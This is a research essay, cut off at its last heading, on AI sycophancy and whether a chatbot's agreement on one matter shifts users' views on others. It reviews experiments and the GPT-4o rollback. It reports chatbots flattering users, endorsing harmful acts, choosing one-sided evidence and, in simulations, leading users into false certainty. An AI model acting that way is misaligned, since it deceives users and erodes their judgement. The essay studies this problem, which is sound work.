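# Do agreeable AI advisers shift what users believe about unrelated questions?

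## What would count as an agreeable AI changing someone's wider views?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude tend to agree with their users. Researchers call it sycophancy when an AI system tends to agree with or affirm the user more than the evidence warrants. Experiments on its effects have mostly tested whether users become surer of the opinion the chatbot agreed with. A less studied possibility is that users who are told they are right about one matter become more willing to accept the chatbot's views on other matters, on which it never flattered them. Several other effects could be mistaken for this one, and an example helps to distinguish them.

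Ruth, an invented user, and her sister have stopped speaking. Her sister asked to borrow money for the third time in two years, and Ruth refused and said some harsh things. Ruth tells a chatbot the story, and it replies that she was right to refuse and has clearly thought hard about her boundaries. A week later she asks the same chatbot whether rent control (a legal cap on rents or rent increases) is a good idea, and whether she should get a vaccine her doctor mentioned.

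### Four things that could happen to Ruth

She may become more certain only that she was right to refuse. Her refusal is the flattered claim, meaning the belief, decision or self-image that the AI affirmed. Being more certain of it matters for her and her sister, but it doesn't change her views on housing or medicine.

Ruth may also change her mind about a related question. Spillover is a change in a belief other than the flattered claim, caused by the AI's agreement with that claim. It counts as near spillover when the two beliefs are related in content. For example, Ruth might decide that her sister has always been selfish, or that nobody should lend money to relatives. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tested something close to this with 1,099 people. After one conversation, those who had talked to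 a sycophantic AI put no more blame on the other person in a conflict than those who had talked to a neutral one, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. So the most obvious near spillover in Ruth's case did not appear, at least after a single chat. This doesn't settle whether her view of rent control would change, because a change in how much she trusts the chatbot could affect that view without changing her opinion of her sister.

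Spillover is far when the second question has no link in content to the flattered claim, as with rent control and Ruth's quarrel. Far spillover would have happened if Ruth ended up with a different view of rent control than she would have held had the chatbot stayed neutral about the quarrel. To detect spillover, a researcher would ask her a probe question, which is a question unrelated to the flattered claim.

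In the remaining outcome, Ruth's answer to a question stays the same, but she adopts the chatbot's framing, meaning its choice of which considerations, causes and words define the question. She may have favoured rent control all along and favour it still, but she used to think about whether tenants could stay in their homes and now thinks about how many flats get built. A poll that asked whether she was for or against rent control would record no change. The difference might appear only later, for example when her city proposes to exempt new buildings from the cap and she finds the exemption sensible. Similarly, she could still plan to have the vaccine but now consider only her own odds of falling ill, and no longer the people she might infect.

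### What sycophancy covers

Researchers classify sycophancy in different ways. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper from communication research, distinguishes informational sycophancy (the AI agrees that Sydney is the capital of Australia), cognitive sycophancy (it goes along with the user's interpretations and judgements) and affective sycophancy (it reinforces the user's emotional state). Ibrahim and colleagues sort earlier studies by what the AI went along with: false factual claims, the user's actions in a conflict, the user's political views, or the way the user framed a request for advice.

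To study wider views, it helps to distinguish agreement on facts, agreement on political opinions, and affirmation of the user's actions and self-image. Ruth got affirmation when the chatbot told her that she had acted well and was a thoughtful person. The chatbot also accepted her framing of the quarrel as a matter of boundaries rather than, for instance, what sisters owe each other. On rent control, the chatbot's framing would instead influence hers.

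The phrase "beyond what the evidence warrants" makes the definition hard to apply, because someone has to decide what the evidence warrants. Factual claims can be checked against accepted answers, though people can still dispute those answers. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, describes a test called SycEval that measures both "regressive" sycophancy, where the model conforms to a user who is wrong, and "progressive" sycophancy, where it conforms to a user who is right. Only the regressive kind plainly fits the definition used here.

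Quarrels have no answer key against which to check a chatbot's reply. Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues, whose experiments Iyer also summarises, therefore used disputes in which human readers had judged the user to be in the wrong and the model had taken the user's side. The overreach in Ruth's case is simpler, because the chatbot gave a verdict after hearing only one side of the story.

All of this applies even if the verdict is true, and Ruth may well have been right about the money. Du and colleagues note that a sycophantic reply can be accurate, because its defining feature is that it is geared towards pleasing the user. Accurate agreement could also raise her trust in the chatbot, and some of that extra trust might be deserved.

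### Why training on approval produces it

Training alone can make a chatbot agreeable, without the motive a human flatterer usually has. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes replies, a scoring system built from people's judgements grades them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If people reward agreement even slightly more often than they should, the model becomes more agreeable. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), a paper on language models in law, describes this incentive to agree as inadvertent. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a model can exploit quirks in its human evaluators so that its answers look preferable without being any better.

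People seem to prefer sycophantic AIs. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 participants hold short conversations with three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them, and then choose which to keep talking to. Participants chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging AI were more likely to mention objective advice.

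The best-known example of an agreeable AI is the version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. By 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

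OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company scores each training reply on several signals at once, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes related to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. The resulting model complimented users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Someone in Ruth's position could have received any of these responses as well as reassurance.

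The more instructive part is why nobody stopped the release. OpenAI's standard tests looked fine, and none of those it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. But a small group of users had tried the new version and liked it, and OpenAI went with the users. Approval had helped to cause the problem, and then approval served as the evidence that there wasn't one. (This is OpenAI's own early diagnosis. With several changes bundled into one update, it gives no measure of how much the thumbs contributed.)

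Developers have since reported less sycophancy. According to OpenAI figures repeated in PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies in under 6% of targeted tests, compared with 14.5% for the earlier GPT-4o. In early measurements of real use, the rate fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Anthropic describes sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

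OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports progress on a related problem, emotional reliance. In the tests it describes, simulated users try over long conversations to get the model to break the company's policies. Astra, released in September 2026, did better than its predecessor. That is good news about dependence, but a model could pass such a test and still tell Ruth she was right.

Other evidence suggests that sycophancy has increased. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (roughly, "AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"), Губайловский reports on Stanford researchers who tracked the known weaknesses of language models over the years. Nearly half of the weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but three got worse, including sycophancy. The findings may both be right, since a developer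 using its own test to compare a new model with the last one could find a decrease while researchers using different measures over a longer period found an increase, but the decline isn't settled.

For Ruth, the average rate of sycophancy matters less than the rate for the topic she asks about. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes figures from an Anthropic study of people asking Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Family quarrels are therefore among the topics on which Claude is most likely to be sycophantic. The figures don't cover questions of public policy. If models flatter less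 on those, it would be awkward for Ruth, because a chatbot could take her side about her sister and then give its own view of rent control.

### The chain, and four routes along it

Three things have to happen for the quarrel to change Ruth's mind about rent control. First, the chatbot has to agree with her about her sister. That agreement then has to change how she sees the chatbot (as wise, or as being on her side) or how she sees herself (as a good judge). Finally, this new view has to change her answer about rent control. No experiment appears to have tested the whole sequence, though a recent or little-noticed one may exist.

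Some evidence supports parts of the middle link. In another of their studies, Ibrahim and colleagues had 391 people discuss a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI and then rate the support they got. They report the differences as Cohen's d, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation; 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The sycophantic AI scored higher on esteem support (0.73), emotional support (0.54) and giving people certainty about what to do (0.39). The difference in informational support, meaning practical advice and new perspectives, was 0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

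How much this weakens the hypothesis depends on the kind of trust Ruth would need. If she has to believe the chatbot is well informed before she defers to it on housing policy, the lack of a difference in how informed it seemed counts against the hypothesis. If she only has to feel that the chatbot is on her side, the other results fit the hypothesis. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues provide some support for it, since by Iyer's account participants rated sycophantic responses as both better and more trustworthy.

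The other version of the middle link, where agreement changes Ruth's view of herself, has less support so far. In a three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant evidence that people using the sycophantic AI rated themselves more favourably against the average person than people using the neutral one. If agreement makes Ruth trust the chatbot more, she should move towards its view of rent control, but if it makes her trust her own judgement more, she should hold her existing view more firmly. Both would be spillover, but she would be adopting the chatbot's view only in the first case. A study that averaged the two effects might find no change.

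Sycophancy can also limit its own spillover. Du and colleagues observe that AI sycophancy is mostly reactive, meaning that the model agrees with a position after the user reveals it. If Ruth mentions that she rents and that her landlord has just raised the rent by a fifth, a sycophantic chatbot will probably favour rent control, which gives her no different opinion to adopt. Spillover is most likely where she shows no leaning, as she might with a vaccine she has barely heard of.

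The effect could happen in four ways. Ruth may conclude from the conversation about her sister that the chatbot has good judgement, and so give its answer on rent control more weight. She may also stop looking things up or reading critically, and so miss the chatbot's mistakes and omissions. A firmer view of the quarrel may affect related beliefs, such as what she thinks people in general owe each other. Finally, any slant in the model's answers on rent control will determine which way Ruth's views move as she becomes more trusting or less careful.

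Links between beliefs could change Ruth's mind even if she never asked the chatbot a second question. These links should weaken as the topics grow further apart, so they explain spillover to nearby topics better than spillover to distant ones. A slant in the chatbot's answers leads to spillover only if Ruth trusts the chatbot or checks its answers less. Otherwise, the slant is just the content of an answer that she may or may not find convincing.

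Trust and checking can also work against the hypothesis. Du and colleagues propose that people who process an AI's praise quickly, using rules of thumb, will tend to trust it, while people who stop to ask whether the praise is warranted may trust it less. This is a theory, not a finding, but it suggests that some users could discount the rent-control answer because the chatbot was so nice about the sister.

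### Persuasion and prior agreement

Suppose Ruth's support for rent control starts at 60 on a 100-point scale and drops to 50 after she reads the chatbot's answer. Most or all of that drop could be ordinary persuasion, meaning that the chatbot gave reasons and she found them good. Spillover is only the part of the drop that would not have happened if the chatbot hadn't agreed with her about her sister. If an otherwise identical Ruth read the same answer from a chatbot that had stayed neutral about the quarrel, and her support dropped to 54, then persuasion accounts for six points and spillover for four.

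No two people are identical, so researchers have to compare groups formed at random. One group needs a neutral AI that neither agrees nor disagrees. Without it, researchers couldn't tell whether the agreeable AI had raised trust or the disagreeable one had lowered it. Ibrahim and colleagues show how to build such a neutral version. They gave every version of their AI the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, and varied only how it responded to participants' views.

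Assigning users to groups at random also controls for people who already shared the model's views. If a survey found that heavy users of a chatbot held views on housing similar to those it expressed, the chatbot may have changed their minds. But people who already held those views may have liked the chatbot and kept using it while others left, or the chatbot may have picked up users' opinions and repeated them without changing them. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

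Randomising people doesn't remove the problem that a chatbot's memory can change its later answers. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. If the quarrel is stored in the chatbot's memory, Ruth might get a different answer about rent control, perhaps a warmer one or one tailored to the politics her story suggested. She and the Ruth in the neutral group would then have read different answers as well as felt differently about the chatbot, and the difference in text alone could explain the four points.

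## What does agreement do to the flattered belief itself?

If a chatbot's agreement doesn't change what Ruth thinks about refusing the loan, it is harder to see how it could change what she thinks about rent control. Experiments conflict on this direct effect. In some, people became surer that they were right, but in one large experiment, a chatbot that clearly favoured people's first inclinations still moved them away from those inclinations.

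### Quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They gave 11 models three sets of prompts and had another language model judge whether each reply endorsed what the user had done. The first set was 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. The second was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by posters the forum had voted to be in the wrong. The third was 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed the user's action in 51% of the Reddit cases and 47% of the harmful ones. On the ordinary requests, they endorsed it 48% more than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time.

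Overall, the models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This is best read as 49 percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero by design and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. The rates also exclude replies that took no side, and on the ordinary requests the typical model gave a clear verdict in only 885 of the 3,027 cases. So when chatbots do judge a user's conduct, they are much more likely than people to approve of it.

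The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or didn't. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends.

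People who got the affirming reply rated themselves more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined disputes and 1.04 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or change their behaviour, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points respectively. The effects were smallest for the real quarrels, which are the closest to Ruth's. Even those effects may be larger than she would show. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, that they steered people towards ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, partly so that opinions could change, and a ten-year grudge might shift by less than a point.

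(The university's own summary, Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), has users becoming "less empathetic". That is looser than what the experiments measured. The nearest thing to it is an exploratory analysis of the messages participants wrote to the other person, in which 50% of the affirmed group apologised or admitted fault, against 75% of the rest.)

Participants also rated the affirming AI's replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted its competence and integrity 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return with similar questions. Neither the tone (warm or machine-like) nor the label on the advice (AI or human) changed how right they felt. People trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI rather than a human, but it swayed them just as much. So lower trust does not necessarily mean less influence, at least on the flattered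 claim. However, participants who saw the adviser as objective shifted further, and many described the sycophantic AI as "fair" or "honest".

All of these gaps are measured against an AI that disapproved of the user's behaviour. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes it as instructed to be critical but polite. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral arm, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. The 1.04 points are therefore the difference between people told they were right and people told they were wrong. Some of that difference, possibly most of it, could come from criticised people losing confidence. The same applies to the gap in trust, since criticised people may have trusted the AI less.

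Ibrahim and colleagues, who did use a neutral AI, found no increase in blame for the other person. Blaming the other person isn't the same as feeling in the right, so both findings can be true. But nobody yet knows how much of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the flattery.

### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a better baseline in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first of three experiments, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the ordinary chatbot, some with a version told to validate their view, and some with one told to question it, while a control group talked about cats and dogs. Everyone rated their position on gun control, and how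 certain they were of it, before and after the conversation. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Talking with the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, while talking with the questioning one made them less so. People also saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the questioning one as highly biased.

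The third experiment, with 1,183 people, matters most for spillover because it separated facts from validation, which usually occur together. Some of the agreeable chatbots supplied facts on the user's side, while others only offered validation, and the researchers split the disagreeable ones in the same way. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain people's beliefs were, and validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation.

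If that result holds more widely, we can infer little about spillover from a strong effect on the flattered claim. Facts about gun control can make someone surer about gun control, but they have no obvious bearing on vaccines. Praise could affect how a person treats everything the chatbot says later, but it wasn't what moved opinions here. It made people like the conversation, so any spillover would have to come from their liking it.

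One finding does extend beyond the topic discussed. After talking about politics with a validating chatbot, people rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This may not be spillover, because a chatbot told to validate someone's view of immigration may well compliment their thinking too, which would flatter their self-image directly. The finding is also unsettled, since Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind in a three-week trial.

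### How confirming evidence misleads a careful person

One-sided evidence can mislead even someone who has no vanity. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. A participant sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and has to work out the rule. A natural guess is "even numbers going up by two". In Batista and Griffiths' version, the rule was only that all three numbers are even. To discover this, the participant needs to see a sequence like 8, 2, 14, which fits the rule but not the guess. A sequence like 8, 10, 12 fits both, so it can't show that the guess is wrong.

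Suppose a participant thinks the narrow rule (up by two) and the broad rule (any even numbers) are equally likely, and suppose half of all sequences under the broad rule go up by two. A sequence that goes up by two is then twice as likely under the narrow rule. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, each such sequence doubles the odds in favor of the narrow rule. Belief in the narrow rule rises from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 89%.

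The only error in this reasoning is the assumption that the sequences are a random sample from the true rule. A sycophantic chatbot picks sequences because they match the guess, so the participant would have seen the same three whichever rule was true, and the rise to 89% reflects only the guess.

Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that if people voice each hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it, and the chatbot draws its examples from the hypothesis they voiced, the average belief across many people does not change. In the example, those who guess the narrow rule end the first round with 67% belief in it. Those who guess the broad rule end with either 67% or zero belief in the narrow rule, with equal chances, so the average across everyone is still 50%. People grow surer, on average, of whatever they happened to say, but the group's average belief moves no closer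 to the truth.

Next, 557 people tried the puzzle, each in three rounds with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. Of those using the ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, about the same as the 8.4% whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. When the chatbot showed sequences of even numbers chosen without regard to the guess, 29.5% found it. On a 100-point scale, confidence rose by 5.4 points with the ordinary chatbot and by 9.5 with the confirming one. It fell by 56.8 points with the unrelated sequences, where most people also missed the rule but knew they had.

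A fifth chatbot had instructions to make people feel clever, but none about which sequences to show. Of the people who used it, 11.8% found the rule, if anything a better result than with the ordinary chatbot. So here too, the choice of evidence seems to have mattered more than the compliments.

I put less weight on the idea that the ordinary chatbot made people worse at the puzzle. No group worked without a chatbot, and Wason's original participants, who had none, also mostly tried sequences that fitted their guess. Dropout was also uneven, with 16.1% of the group with unrelated sequences giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

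### A perfect reasoner who still goes wrong

Three rounds about even numbers can't do much harm. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulate a hundred rounds on a computer, with no human participants. They had in mind people such as Eugene Torres, an accountant who, within weeks of talking to a chatbot, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe.

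The simulated user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe, and she starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion, saying "safe" as often as she currently believes it.
2. The bot looks at two pieces of news, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. The bot reports one of them. An impartial bot picks at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic bot reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, inventing it if necessary.
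4. She updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot is impartial.

The researchers vary how often the bot behaves sycophantically, from never to always, and run 10,000 conversations at each setting. They count a run as a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes at least 99% confident of the false answer. Each report shifts the user's odds by a factor of 1.5, so a user who starts at 50% needs only twelve more reports for the false answer than against it to pass 99%.

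Catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an impartial bot, but half of the runs with an always sycophantic bot ended in one. The user never hears anything true from the always sycophantic bot, so the outcome depends on which opinion she voiced first. Even a bot that was sycophantic in one round out of ten produced significantly more spirals than the impartial bot. If the user happens to lean toward one opinion early on, she becomes more likely to voice it again, and the bot supports it each time without aiming to convince her of anything.

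Forbidding the bot to lie helped, but spirals still became more common as sycophancy increased. Even when the claim is true, there is a 64% chance in each round that at least one of the two news items points the wrong way, so a truthful bot can often find real support for a false belief.

Making the simulated user suspicious helped more. Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies, but who has to work out how sycophantic this one is while also working out the truth. If the bot flatters her most of the time, she notices, stops learning from it and stays close to 50%. A moderately sycophantic bot is harder to detect, because a run of supportive replies could mean that it is flattering her or that she is right, and in some conversations the replies happen to fit the wrong explanation better. When between 10% and 50% of replies were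 sycophantic, spirals remained significantly more common than with an impartial bot. A bot limited to true statements did more damage to this suspicious user than one that made things up. The researchers suspect this is because selected truths leave fewer signs of selection.

The simulation shows that sycophancy could mislead someone who makes no errors of logic. It can't show how often this happens to people, who have doctors, newspapers and friends as well as a chatbot. In the simulation, an ideal user who meets constant agreement concludes that the bot is unreliable, whereas people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the agreeable AI more than the critical one. This difference matters for spillover.

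### An agreeable chatbot that moderated people

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran the broadest test so far and found the opposite. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, from a set of 30. Some had a right answer, like estimating a tax bill. Others were matters of taste or conscience, like how much money to share with a stranger, or whether to support a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided at once or talked for about three minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Those who used the chatbot usually stated their leaning in their first message.

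The chatbot was plainly sycophantic. It used agreeable and flattering language on all 30 tasks, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. The study included a survey of 249 researchers, 82% of whom predicted that such a chatbot would push people further in the direction they already leaned.

Chatting brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Without a chat, their choices were about one standard deviation apart. After a chat, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, a reduction of roughly a fifth. The gap narrowed detectably on ten tasks, by a lenient statistical standard, and widened on only one, which asked what two bags of coffee were worth. The effect did not differ significantly between moral and non-moral decisions.

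A second version of the chatbot suggests that people were not immune to flattery. It had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it, and 77% of the considerations it raised were supportive. With this version, the gap was about the same size as with no chat at all, so the added sycophancy did push people towards their leanings. With the ordinary chatbot, something else had a stronger effect in the opposite direction.

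Conlon and Schwardmann think people responded to the information the chatbot gave them. One participant was leaning towards signing up for a lot of tedious counting jobs. The chatbot agreed that more jobs would mean more money, then warned that the work gets tiring sooner than people expect. Someone leaning towards taking the jobs has probably thought about the money but may not have thought about the tedium, so one opposing point can outweigh several supporting ones. Consistent with this explanation, the ordinary chatbot improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on the tasks that had right answers.

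The results also count against the idea that people noticed the flattery and reacted against it. If they had, the more sycophantic chatbot should have moderated their views more, but it moderated them less.

A smaller study points to weak effects in either direction. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three proposals with an AI: stronger social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each person got one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two others had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the baseline had no special instructions.

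People changed their rating of the proposal in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions of the AI. Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, again with no significant difference between versions. People became less sure more often with the objective AI (13.9% of discussions) than with the baseline (3.6%), although the overall test for this outcome fell just short of significance after correction for the number of tests. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on opinions. It also had no group without an AI, so some of the rise in confidence may come just from talking a subject through.

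### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict between these results comes from their different comparison groups. Cheng and colleagues compared an affirming AI with a disapproving one and found a large gap. Rathje and colleagues compared validating and questioning chatbots with a chat about pets, and found that the validating ones made people surer or more extreme while the questioning ones made them less so. Conlon and Schwardmann report that the ordinary chatbots in those political experiments had no effect. In their own experiment, the ordinary chatbot moderated people's views and the more sycophantic one left them where they would have been anyway. All three sets of results suggest that people end up surer or more extreme after talking to a more agreeable AI than after talking to a less agreeable one. They differ on how much agreement it takes to make someone more extreme than if they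 had never asked.

The tipping point seems to lie above three supportive considerations in every four for the decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied, and it is probably lower for a quarrel. A chatbot can offer a new consideration only if it has information the user hasn't given it. It has plenty about lotteries, tax and investment funds, but only what Ruth typed about her sister. It could still prompt Ruth to consider how the refusal looked to her sister, but Cheng and colleagues found that their sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person's perspective. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that flattery might have a larger effect in matters tied to identity or ego, and none of their 30 tasks involved judging something the participant had already done to somebody.

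By that reasoning, agreement about her sister is the kind most likely to entrench Ruth's view, while even an agreeable answer about rent control would probably contain something she hadn't considered. None of these experiments included a probe question, so they don't show whether the quarrel would change how she took that answer.

The more consistent result is an increase in confidence. It rose in the number puzzle with the ordinary chatbot, in Naveed and Fain's discussions, and in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, where it rose by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations while people's choices became more moderate. Some of the extra confidence in that experiment was deserved, since accuracy also improved. But the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty further while apparently correcting fewer errors, roughly as Batista and Griffiths would predict.

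The comparison group matters for trust as well. In Naveed and Fain's study, people trusted the objective AI less than the baseline, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't trust the openly sycophantic versions any more than the baseline. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Frank disagreement seems to reduce trust in an AI, while flattery beyond the usual level doesn't seem to increase it, perhaps because people already trust an ordinary chatbot as much as agreement can make them.

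### Reducing sycophancy at the source

Models are usually highly sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations. They found no significant trend in either direction since 2024. The simplest way to try to reduce sycophancy is to tell the model not to be sycophantic. Developers can also try further training or activation steering, which means adjusting a model's internal signals while it runs.

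On one set of survey questions where 50% would be neutral, Naveed and Fain's objective version agreed with the user's stated view 54.8% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the baseline. The objective version accepted the user's framing of a situation in 20% of replies, compared with 50% for the baseline. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline.

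The instruction to put accuracy first helped less with quarrels. The researchers described each of 1,591 conflicts from both sides, as if Ruth and her sister had each asked the same chatbot who was to blame. In 25% of cases, the baseline told both parties that they weren't in the wrong. With the instruction, it still did so in 19%.

People rated the objective AI lower than the baseline for trust, respect and satisfaction, even though it was instructed to stay respectful. The results don't show whether people minded the disagreement or the way the AI expressed it. Either way, a company that tunes its models to user ratings would have a reason to make them less objective.

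Users can also give the chatbot less to agree with by asking a question instead of stating a view. Naveed and Fain didn't test this directly, but two of their results suggest it should help. They asked for feedback on the same poems, arguments and mathematical work with and without a remark from the user. When the remark was that the user really liked the piece, the baseline's feedback was more positive than without it in 95% of the comparisons that weren't ties. They also gave all four versions a general knowledge test whose questions contained no hint of what the user believed. The strongly sycophantic version scored 53.6% and the objective one 53.0%. The strongly sycophantic version scored 8.7% on a different set of questions, where the user pressed it to accept a wrong answer.

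People may not think to word their questions neutrally unless prompted. Batista and Griffiths cite research on web searches by Leung and Urminsky, who found that people tend to type something like "caffeine health risks" instead of asking about caffeine's effects, and don't notice that the wording tilts the results. Ruth could ask "Should I have lent my sister the money?" without saying that she thinks she was right to refuse. She would probably get a more balanced answer about the loan, but it would still be based on her own account of her sister's three requests in two years, the third of which she refused.

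## Why would agreement on one matter make an adviser seem right about another?

Ruth can't easily check what the chatbot tells her about rent control. She would have to read the research, and perhaps wait years to see what happened to rents in her city. But she has talked to it about her sister, and it agreed with her. The clearest evidence that people judge an adviser by whether it agreed with them about something else comes from an experiment that didn't involve AI.

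### Four strangers and a meaningless task

Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, had Americans alternate between two tasks. In one, they said whether they agreed with political statements, for example that a lower voting age would get young people interested in politics. In the other, they sorted coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". Participants thought a rule determined which shapes were blaps, but the correct answers were random. After each answer, they saw how another person had answered the same question. For the shapes, they then learned who had been right.

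The "other people" were really four computer programs, each with an animal photo in place of a face. Two agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on only 20%. In each pair, one program was right about 80% of the shapes and the other about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Participants saw each program answer 20 political questions and 20 shape questions, then judged 120 new shapes. For each new shape, they guessed, chose which of two programs to consult, saw its answer and could change their own. They expected a bonus for doing well, so it made sense to consult the program that was better at shapes.

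In the table, the first figure in each cell comes from this experiment, with 97 people, and the second from a repeat with 101.

| Source | Rated competence at shapes (0–100) | Share of consultations | Answers changed after it disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, accurate | 75 / 72 | 33% / 33% | 62% / 58% |
| Like-minded, guessing | 69 / 67 | 30% / 27% | 57% / 45% |
| Dissenting, accurate | 63 / 62 | 24% / 23% | 58% / 52% |
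| Dissenting, guessing | 56 / 58 | 13% / 18% | 42% / 41% |

In the first experiment, people thought a source that shared their politics but only guessed at the shape task was better at it than an accurate source that disagreed with them politically (69 against 63). They also consulted the like-minded source more often (30% of choices against 24%). Political agreement raised a source's competence rating by 12 or 13 points, while being good at the task raised it by only 6 or 7.

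The design explains some of that imbalance. The sources differed by 60 percentage points in how often they agreed and by only 30 in how often they were right, so agreement was easier to spot. The researchers also let people continue only if they could tell which sources were more similar to them, which removed 57 of 154 people in the first experiment and 85 of 186 in the second. They did not screen people for noticing who was accurate. The results therefore describe people who knew who agreed with them, as Ruth would.

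The difference in ratings appeared again in the second experiment (67 against 62), but the difference in consultations (27% against 23%) was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that like-minded sources had more influence is weaker still. Among equally accurate sources, the like-minded one changed people's minds more often. But although people overrated the like-minded guesser, it changed their minds only about as often as the accurate dissenter in the first experiment, and less often in the second.

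As Zhang and Rand (2023) point out in *Sincere or motivated?*, the influence measure is also flawed. Participants picked whom to hear from, so the comparison between sources wasn't fair. For instance, someone might consult a dissenter only when she had no idea about a shape, and she would then change her answer often, no matter whom she had asked.

Zhang and Rand removed that choice. They had 3,206 Americans rate the accuracy of ten non-political news headlines, such as a cardiologist's warning about the keto diet. Participants then saw a rating from someone who had voted for either Trump or Biden, and could revise their own. The rating they saw always matched the average verdict of professional fact-checkers, so only the adviser's politics varied. Democrats moved their ratings less towards the adviser's when the adviser was a Trump voter. Republicans showed no such bias. This confirms that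 political distance can reduce a source's influence on an unrelated question, but only for half of the sample.

In both experiments, the sources had supposedly given their answers before the participant arrived, so participants had no reason to suspect flattery. But Ruth's chatbot answered after hearing her side, and that difference matters a great deal.

### Warmth or inference

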